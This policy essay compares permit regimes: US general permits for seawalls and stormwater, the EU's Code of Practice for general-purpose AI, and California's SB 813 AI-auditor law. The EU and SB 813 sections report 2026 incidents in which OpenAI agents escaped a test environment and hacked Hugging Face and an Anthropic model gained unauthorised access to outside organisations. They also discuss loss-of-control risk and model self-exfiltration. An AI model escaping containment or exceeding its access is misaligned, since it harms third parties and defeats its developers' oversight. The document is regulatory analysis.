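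The article grew into a project for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. ACUS's *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015) urged agencies to design permits that keep burdens low while maintaining the required protections. In *Comment on The Permit Power Revisited* (2016), Benn and Fewell drew on their experience as senior officials in EPA's water office and thought the article might as well have been called "The Case for General Permits".

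Biber and Ruhl focus mainly on activities that many people carry out, each doing a little harm that adds up to a lot. In their essay in The Regulatory Review, they give greenhouse gas emissions as the classic example and predict that such problems will become more common. An agency cannot examine millions of small sources one by one, and exempting them would do nothing to reduce the total harm. With a general permit, it can require the same modest precaution of everyone.

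This is in tension with their default rule, which reserves general permits for activities whose *cumulative* harm is low and is based partly on the Corps' statutory test. The two are compatible if the permit's conditions reduce the total harm to an acceptable level. But a general permit usually limits what each user may do without limiting the number of users.

### Seawalls and cumulative damage

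In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) do not dispute the theory but accuse the Corps of abusing it. They point out that Congress never defined "minimal" harm and that general permits save the Corps staff time and political trouble. Environmental groups can afford to challenge only a few of the permits in court, so the Corps has little reason to restrain itself. Their example is Nationwide Permit 13. Two of the three worked for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was then suing over that permit, so they were hardly neutral, but their argument about the Corps' incentives does not depend on their neutrality.

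A single 500-foot seawall may do little damage, but if a thousand landowners each built one, they would wall off about 95 miles of shore, in many cases without notifying the Corps. *A Wall Impervious to Facts* reports that bulkheads and seawalls already line 14% of the nation's coasts and could line nearly a third by 2100. It also reports that they speed up erosion beneath the wall and drastically reduce the variety of life between the tides. These figures include walls built under any kind of permission, so they cannot be used to work out how much of the damage is due to Nationwide Permit 13.

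The permit may also have steered landowners towards the more harmful option. A "living shoreline" protects a bank with materials such as plants and oyster shells, and generally does less ecological damage than a wall such as a bulkhead. *Federal Regulation of Living Shorelines*, a set of slides by Sapp (2016), put the review time at one day for a bulkhead and three to four months for a living shoreline. Researchers at Duke University's Nicholas Institute found that the criteria for general permits were too narrow, which pushed many ecologically beneficial projects into the slower and more expensive individual permit process. The Corps introduced a nationwide permit for living shorelines in 2017. In 2026 it added a note to Nationwide Permit 13 encouraging softer methods, but declined to state a preference for them.

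Critics also complained in the latest round of comments that the permit's category was too loose because the structures it covers are not "similar in nature". The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers replied that similar does not mean identical and that the phrase gives it broad discretion. It has used that discretion to list AI data centres, drug factories and storage facilities as examples in its current permit for commercial and institutional developments.

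The Corps replied that it checks for cumulative damage at three levels. Headquarters estimates the national effects of each permit before issuing it, regional officials do the same for their own areas, and district engineers consider the surroundings when they review a notification. If the damage in an area approaches the limit, the Corps can tighten or suspend the permit there.

This system is reasonable in design, but it has two gaps. The Corps keeps records of the projects people report to it, so it must partly guess how many small seawalls there are. It also measures the effects of each five-year permit against the current state of the environment, which includes the damage done under earlier versions. A permit could therefore add a little harm every five years and pass the test each time, even if the total harm since the Corps issued its first nationwide permits in 1977 was large.

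Biber and Ruhl had acknowledged several of these problems. They noted the criticism that the Corps' general permits make violations hard to find and prosecute, and warned that political pressure could turn general permits into a way of lowering standards. Their theory also suggests that agencies could address these problems without individual permits by requiring every user to notify them, as factories must under the stormwater permit. Many commenters asked the Corps to do this for Nationwide Permit 13, but it kept the existing thresholds.

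Pipelines raise a different version of the problem because the Corps can treat each river crossing as a separate project. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines, Protests, and General Permits* (2016), a blog post about the Dakota Access oil pipeline, contrasted such cases with projects that are small as a whole. A crossing may do very little harm even if the pipeline does a great deal. The Corps responds that it considers all the crossings together when it reviews a notification, and that Congress gave it no authority over the pipeline's operation or the oil inside it.

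### Whether stormwater permits keep water clean

EPA's figures for its stormwater permit show how many facilities it covers and what they must do, but not whether rivers are cleaner. In 2026 the agency's water office judged that letting the 90 new facilities operate without a permit would not harm public health or the environment, because they would meet the same pollution requirements as existing ones. That is true only if they comply, and Hall gives no compliance rate for the 2,200 facilities already covered or measurements of the water downstream.

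Compliance is hard to measure from the permit's records, because each facility inspects its own site and collects its own samples. A scrapyard that never files a notice of intent does not appear in the records. A convincing study would have to find such sites independently, then compare their runoff with that of similar facilities under the permit. It would also need samples from before and after each facility joined, since firms that choose to file may already have been cleaner.

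## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's Code of Practice gives AI developers weaker protection than the Clean Water Act's permit shield. The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, and the voluntary Code describes one way to meet them. A company that signs and follows the Code can expect easier treatment from the regulator, but doing so does not guarantee that it has complied with the AI Act.

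Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code in a process with more than 1,400 participants, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for the few providers of the most advanced models.

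### Binding duties and ways of meeting them

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider to document its models, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", generally those above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

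These duties are vague, so a provider may not know how much testing is enough. EU product law usually settles such questions with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2*, compliance with such a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity". The regulator must then assume, unless it can show otherwise, that the provider meets the duties the standard covers.

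The Code is a stopgap while the standards bodies develop harmonised standards (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes (INNOQ, *Article 56*). Under Articles 53 and 55, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must find another way to satisfy the Commission that it complies.

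| Route | What the provider must show | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | That it meets the standard | The Commission must presume compliance with the duties covered |
| Code of Practice | That it follows the Code | The Commission accepts this as a way to demonstrate compliance, but need not presume it |
| The provider's own methods | That they are "alternative adequate means" | The Commission assesses them case by case |

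The difference between the first two rows may matter little in everyday supervision, because the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following a Code it had called adequate. It would matter more in court, where a company with a presumption of conformity can make the Commission prove its case, while a signatory may have to argue that the Code covered the duty in question.

The EU made this difference explicit in 2026. Under the original Article 56, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, removed that power. According to its preamble, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission must instead assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles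 53 and 55, and publish its assessment.

The amendment changed very little for current signatories, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had already found the Code adequate in 2025. But it removed a route by which the Code might have gained a stronger status. Article 55(2) also still refers to an "approved" code, even though the Commission can no longer formally approve one. The preamble states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", and a court would probably read "approved" in that sense.

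### What a signatory to the safety chapter must do

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It gives the framework to the AI Office and reviews it at least once a year. It must also make particular people responsible for managing the risks, and must not retaliate against staff who report concerns to the authorities.

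For each model, the signatory has to consider at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It tests the model, works out how each kind of harm might come about, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searched properly and found nobody suitable.

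The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must deal with them, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, before it goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. This is the most demanding promise in the chapter, but the company largely sets its own limits on acceptable risk, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both keep the promise and release very different models.

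The signatory must also protect the model from theft by outsiders and its own staff, and prevent the model from copying itself out of the company's systems. By the time of release, the signatory sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The signatory does not need the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model, so the Code is not a licence.

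After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. It has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved.

### What signing brings

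The main benefit of signing is that the AI Office will focus on whether a signatory follows the Code instead of assessing each of its practices against the Act. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers get if they prove compliance in other ways. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently.

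Signatories were also promised leniency in the first year. If they did not carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them to comply. Like the American promises to firms with bird protection plans, this promise concerned enforcement and did not change the law.

The Commission published the promise in two versions. On its question-and-answer page, it said it would not treat such companies as having broken their commitments or "reproach them for violating the AI Act". On a second page, it said more cautiously that the AI Office "will not necessarily consider" them to have broken their commitments. In principle, EU courts protect people who rely on an authority's assurances, but only if those assurances were precise, unconditional and consistent. The more cautious version could therefore weaken a company's claim to have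 relied on the firmer one.

The good-faith year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, withholding information or giving false answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring an order to fix a problem. It must first show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently".

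A signatory that followed a Code the Commission had judged adequate has a good argument that it was not negligent. If the Commission still imposes a fine, Article 101 requires it to take account of commitments made under a code. The article does not specify how much weight those commitments should have, or that they must always reduce the fine. A company that made commitments and then ignored them is unlikely to get much of a reduction.

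Suppose, with invented figures, that the €20 billion company has a 2% chance each year of receiving the maximum fine, and that signing would cut the fine by a quarter. Signing would then save it an expected €3 million a year. This is a small sum for the company, but signing may cost it little, because Article 55 requires it to manage the same risks whether it signs or not.

### What signing does not bring

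Signing the Code does not exempt a company from investigation or fines, or change its duties under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. The 2026 amendments strengthened the AI Office's powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own models. A chatbot may have to meet separate rules even if the model behind it complies with the Code.

The Code also does not protect a company from private claims. People who suffer harm can sue under national law, where a court may, but need not, treat compliance with the Code as evidence of care. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU planned rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable, but shelved them. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, complain that this left a gap in the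 law.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of that gap. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person need only prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but it would struggle to use this defence for following a voluntary Code. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a business that loses money because of an AI model has to rely on other national law.

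### Who signed and who refused

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. No large Chinese developer was on the first list.

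Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It supported the chapter it signed but objected to the rest of the code, and called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any part of the Code, according to the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations and only helps providers meet existing ones.

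Meta's complaint has some merit. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). But Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, without mentioning outside experts. The Code turns this requirement into a general expectation of external testing. If the Commission reads the Act in light of the Code, companies that refused to sign may still have to do much of what the Code contains.

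Companies that do not sign the Code still have every duty under the Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission advised them to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code point by point. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about what they were doing. Meta may have kept some flexibility by refusing to sign, but it has probably also taken on more paperwork.

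### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to fix problems and impose fines (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also cut off a company's access to the EU market. Before August, the Commission often depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*).

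The AI Office first used its new powers in late August, when it sent two sets of formal requests for information. In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Other companies had apparently avoided these requests by taking part in such talks.

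The most serious matter so far involves two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents (European Commission).

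Virkkunen said in November that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on the 6th, asking how many incidents had happened, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). She confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is also a problem for the Code, because its reporting deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of an incident.

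Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating the two companies. Virkkunen was more cautious, saying that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations were a possibility.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says that the law applies from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

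The text of the exemption seems to support the lawyers' argument for unreleased models, but the argument is weaker for models already on sale. Signatories to the Code promise to manage risks during development, but this may not settle the question. The Commission says the Code cannot extend the Act, so if the Act does not apply to testing, the Commission could not fine a company for breaking that promise.

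The timing also helps the companies. An Associated Press report shows that both had disclosed the hacks by 31 July 2026 (KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*), so the hacks happened while the good-faith promise was still in force and before the Commission could fine anyone. The promise covered signatories that were slow to implement all their commitments, and a company might try to argue that this included poor containment of its test environments.

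### Whether voluntary schemes change behaviour

Critics of voluntary codes argue that companies sign them for publicity and then change little. The best evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice in areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. For years they assessed their own progress, and independent certification became compulsory only in the 2000s.

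Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical facilities, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Using the government's register of toxic releases, they weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Dirtier firms were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

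A comparison like this can mislead if members and non-members differ in unmeasured ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining from other differences between firms, they used factors that made a firm more likely to join but should not have affected its pollution directly. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase would have offset roughly four years of that decline.

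The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants with a similar method and estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. That is a remarkably large effect for a programme without compulsory outside checks, and the estimate holds only if the factors they chose have no other influence on accidents. Still, it is a good reason not to conclude that voluntary schemes never work.

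The two results are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and frightens the neighbours of every other chemical firm, while much of the damage from routine pollution falls on people who may never know its source. Firms may have used the programme to avoid losses they would bear themselves, and done little about harm to others. An AI developer might similarly follow the Code carefully to prevent embarrassing failures, such as a highly visible hack, and less carefully where the harm would be hard to trace.

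One reply to the critics is that the EU Code rests on binding law. Responsible Care asked chemical companies to go further than pollution laws required, and a member that did not do so risked little more than its place in the programme. A developer that ignores the Code must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, and can be fined if it does not. The AI Office also receives signatories' frameworks and reports, whereas members of Responsible Care mostly checked their own compliance. King and Lenox attribute their results largely to the lack of sanctions, so their study is stronger evidence against unenforced codes than against codes in general.

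This reply is persuasive about the design, but it depends on the Commission enforcing Article 55. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to the New Indian Express. Agence Europe gave a figure of 140 earlier in the year, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The office has to supervise some of the richest companies in the world, most of them American, while the US government objects to European penalties on its technology firms. American export controls also delayed the EU's testing of Mythos by months. When Virkkunen spoke in November, the Commission was still sending questions and had not announced a fine against any model provider.

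## Certification by private auditors: California's SB 813

The EU's Code relies on a public regulator to check compliance and gives signatories no protection from private claims. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposed by contrast that private auditors do most of the checking and that developers who satisfied them be protected from many lawsuits. California's legislature took up a version of this proposal in 2025 as SB 813. The version the governor signed in September 2026 kept the auditors but almost none of the legal protection.

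### Ball's proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a legislature create a commission to license private organisations, each of which would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. A frontier developer could choose one of these organisations, show that it met that organisation's standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, it would get a safe harbour from all tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer.

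The auditors might look for hidden weaknesses in training data, test how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, and check that the developer watches for illicit requests. Ball would have them assess the whole company instead of each model, because developers now adjust their models almost weekly.

The commission would judge whether an auditor was competent and independent of the industry. It could investigate auditors and withdraw their licences, but it would have no broad power to make rules. Ball wants it to license several auditors, so that they compete on cost and try different methods. He takes much of this from a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They proposed that firms should have to pick a private regulator but be free to switch. Under Ball's proposal, developers could forgo certification and remain subject to ordinary tort law, and he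 regards their choice as a kind of market test between the two.

That test would show only what developers prefer. The people whom a misused model might harm would have no say in it, so the test could still favour a scheme that was worse for them.

### The case against tort law

Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, because people use telephones for so many purposes that no company could pay for all the resulting harm. He thinks this applies even more strongly to AI, because liability for negligence depends on whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost anything a person might do is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines that one of a group of ape-like humans finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent, and starts selling it. If the seller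 had to pay for all the harm that anyone later did with human intelligence, nobody would stay in that business for long.

The comparison is fair about AI's range of uses, but less fair about the developer's control over them. A power company cannot tell whether a customer is using its electricity to forge documents, but an AI developer can often monitor requests and train its model to refuse some of them. Ball lists these among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Foreseeability is also only part of a negligence claim, since the victim must still prove that the developer was careless.

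Ball also objects on practical grounds that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they leave few precedents. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed an American, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. He argues that developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download would face something close to strict liability, since a claimant could always argue that a closed model would have been safer.

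In an earlier essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he adds that liability can discourage candour. A developer that discovers an unlikely but disastrous risk that is expensive to fix may keep quiet so that it can later argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This incentive is real, but a company that hid a warning would look much worse if its internal documents came out in court.

Finally, Ball points out that only about half the money defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims. Most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. In the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries, about 85% of the money reaches victims. These figures support paying victims more efficiently, as the vaccine programme does, but Ball would replace lawsuits over misuse with audits, which don't compensate victims at all.

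### Liabilities that would remain

Under Ball's plan, a certified developer would still be liable for accidents on its premises, injuries to its workers and harm from its own use of its models. He gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding strangers. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they hacked Hugging Face, and a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over it. Statutes on civil rights, consumer protection and the environment would still apply. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the safe harbour entirely.

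Ball's proposal would protect a developer from many claims for damages, but not from a government agency enforcing a statute. The Clean Water Act's permit shield does the reverse, since it does not affect private claims for damages.

In an earlier essay, Ball proposed removing all tort liability in the state. One reader replied that this was too extreme, because companies need a reason to care about outcomes as well as procedures. In the later paper, Ball limits the protection to misuse by others and suggests some weaker versions.

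In one of these, the safe harbour would cover only harms below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, the developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection at all. This would keep some liability for the worst disasters, but a developer that owed nothing for $490 million of damage might owe the full amount for $510 million, so both sides would dispute the damage estimate. Ball recognises that damages are hard to estimate without a trial, and suggests that the statute name a neutral party to estimate them.

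Another version would replace the safe harbour with a rebuttable presumption covering every kind of tort claim. This protection would be broader but weaker, and Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

In every version of the bill, an auditor could withdraw protection from a developer that broke the standards. If the commission revoked an auditor's licence, all of that auditor's clients would lose their protection at once.

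### SB 813, from immunity to evidence

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Its official sponsor (in California, the outside group promoting a bill) was Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow. Ball wrote that he had no role in drafting any legislation. Fathom hoped to become one of the auditors and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

The version of 26 March 2025 required the state's Attorney General to designate at least one auditor. An applicant would submit a plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" against injury and property damage, including from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape human control. The Attorney General could approve or reject the plan but could not change it. Approval lasted three years, but the Attorney General could revoke it sooner, for instance if the auditor systematically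 ignored its plan or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

Under SB 813, a defendant would have an affirmative defence if an auditor had certified the AI model or application at the time of the injury. The defendant would have to prove only that the certificate existed, and could win even if it had been careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), therefore treated the defence as an immunity.

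This went well beyond what Ball's paper proposed. The bill covered all AI, not just frontier models, and protected companies that deployed a certified product as well as its developer. The protection applied whatever had caused the harm, including the defendant's own mistakes. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so a reckless company would have kept its protection.

The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 on 29 April 2025, but only after McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Under the new version, a court would assume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, and deployers would get no protection. The presumption was about as weak as a presumption can be, because the claimant could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption".

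The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that the presumption might encourage people to bring claims, which would cost the courts about $10,500 a day in staff time. It is unclear why a rule that helps defendants would attract claimants. The committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the bill made no further progress that year.

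McNerney brought the bill back in January 2026 with a new state commission in place of the Attorney General. The auditors became "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state designates to assess AI systems. Neither the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) nor the official digest reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) lists a presumption of care among this version's provisions. The floor analysis mentions a presumption when discussing court costs, but that passage repeats the previous year's estimate almost word for word. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

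By June, the bill called for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for judging whether a system met state law and a more demanding one for systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records that McNerney then agreed to add a sentence under which an audit against one of these standards would be relevant to a claim in a lawsuit but would not settle it. The legislature kept that sentence, with small changes, but removed the commission and both sets of standards before the final votes on 30 August.

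| Version | Who would oversee the auditors | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Attorney General | The claim fails, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| 1 May 2025 | Attorney General | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
| 5 January 2026 | A new commission | None listed in the Senate's summaries |
| July 2026 | A new commission and its parent agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
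| Enacted, 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### What the enacted law provides

The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to the official text of the enacted law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Some summaries, including the one GovBuddy prints above the statute, still describe the abandoned commission.

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors should apply, which of them qualify and when it may suspend them. Senator McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so California could have no designated auditor for that whole year.

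When it sets the criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An auditor may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Grounds for suspension include misleading audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

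Each designated auditor must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes to its funding or governance that bear on its independence. The 2025 versions would have required much more, including combined results from the auditor's assessments and the risks it had found. The enacted law omits these requirements, so the public may learn much less about the AI than about the auditors.

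Section 8898.4 makes audits voluntary for anyone developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. It also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This is very close to the ordinary common-law rule on compliance. The new sentence may save a developer from having to argue that the jury should hear about the audit. But it applies whether or not the system passed, so a claimant could use a failed audit against the developer. The auditor also does not need to be designated by the state.

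The sentence also leaves some doubt about which standards count. The commission would have published its own standards, but the agency's main task is to consider existing ones and set criteria for auditors, who propose their own methods when they apply. A court may have to decide whether an auditor's private method is a standard "identified" under the law.

### Victims without a remedy

The Judiciary Committee's main objection to the original immunity was that it would leave injured people with nobody to sue. Suppose a company bought certified driving software, noticed serious safety problems and put cars running it on public roads anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The auditor might lose its designation, but that would not help the family. A coalition of advocacy groups gave the example of an armed drone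 that shoots down an airliner by mistake.

The committee also thought that immunity would make accidents more likely, because a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. A company using a certified product might avoid investigating its dangers, because knowing less would make it harder to prove that the company had caused harm intentionally.

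Ball's narrower design deals with the driving example. It would protect only the developer, so the family could still sue the company that ran the cars, and he would leave self-driving cars to existing law anyway. The design does not help someone defrauded by a person who used a certified model and cannot pay damages. Ball answers that audits are meant to prevent such harm. If audits worked, fewer people would be harmed, but those who were would still bear their own losses.

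Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that the immunity was unnecessary. It said that a company could tell the court it had followed an auditor's standards if they were good, and that an injured person should not lose a claim because the standards were poor. The enacted law largely follows this reasoning.

### Auditors who compete on leniency

A developer that can choose its auditor may choose the least demanding one. The Judiciary Committee warned that auditors competing for clients would therefore lower their standards. The committee based this argument on the auditors' incentives and cited no evidence from other industries, but the worry is reasonable, and Ball shares it.

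Ball's remedy is the threat that the state will revoke an auditor's licence. In an example from his essay, two developers use the same lax auditor, which has agreed to overlook some of one developer's shortcuts. That developer releases a model with a well-known weakness, and an attacker steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. The state revokes the auditor's licence, and both developers lose their protection. The developer that did nothing wrong can find a new auditor, but the one that took shortcuts may struggle to. He argues that developers, knowing this could happen, have a reason to avoid an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

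Whether the threat works depends on how likely revocation is and how long the developer would go without protection. Suppose that protection is worth $10 million a year to a developer and that meeting a lenient auditor's standards costs $3 million a year less than meeting a strict one's. If revocation would leave the developer unprotected for a year, it should choose the strict auditor only if the yearly chance of revocation is above 30%. If regaining protection would take five years, any chance above 6% would be enough. The threat would also be stronger if revocation exposed the developer to claims over the harm that prompted it.

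A government might hesitate to use such a blunt power, especially if one auditor covered much of a small industry. Under the March 2025 bill, it might also have missed the problem, because the Attorney General would have relied largely on the auditor's annual report and the auditor's review of its own independence.

The enacted law bans fees that depend on the audit's result, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But a company can still switch auditors after a harsh audit, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 suggests funding evaluators with government money or a common fund, so that they don't rely on the developers they assess.

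The weak legal effect of a Californian audit probably does more to encourage thorough audits than any of these rules. Immunity would protect a developer equally whether its auditor was strict or careless. When an audit is only evidence, a claimant can show that it was superficial, and the court can then ignore it. A developer that wants to persuade a jury therefore has some reason to pay for a thorough audit.

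### Auditing without settled standards

Certification also depends on auditors knowing how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A reader of Ball's essay objected that no existing AI safety assessment was nearly good enough to support a certificate. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups made a similar complaint about a related bill, calling the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked agreed procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources to audit complex systems.

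Ball replies that competition between auditors will produce good methods. He expects auditors to use AI, for example to write new tests or monitor developers continuously, and he thinks a single regulator following fixed rules would be slower to try such things. Anthropic argued similarly in 2024 that the way to learn what testing should involve was to build a prototype and gather evidence.

These are good reasons to start auditing, but they don't justify immunity while the methods are immature. If early audits are experiments, some will miss serious dangers, and under the March 2025 bill the victims would have borne the resulting losses. California's enacted law suits this stage better because it first establishes who is qualified to audit and lets a court disregard an audit that proves worthless.

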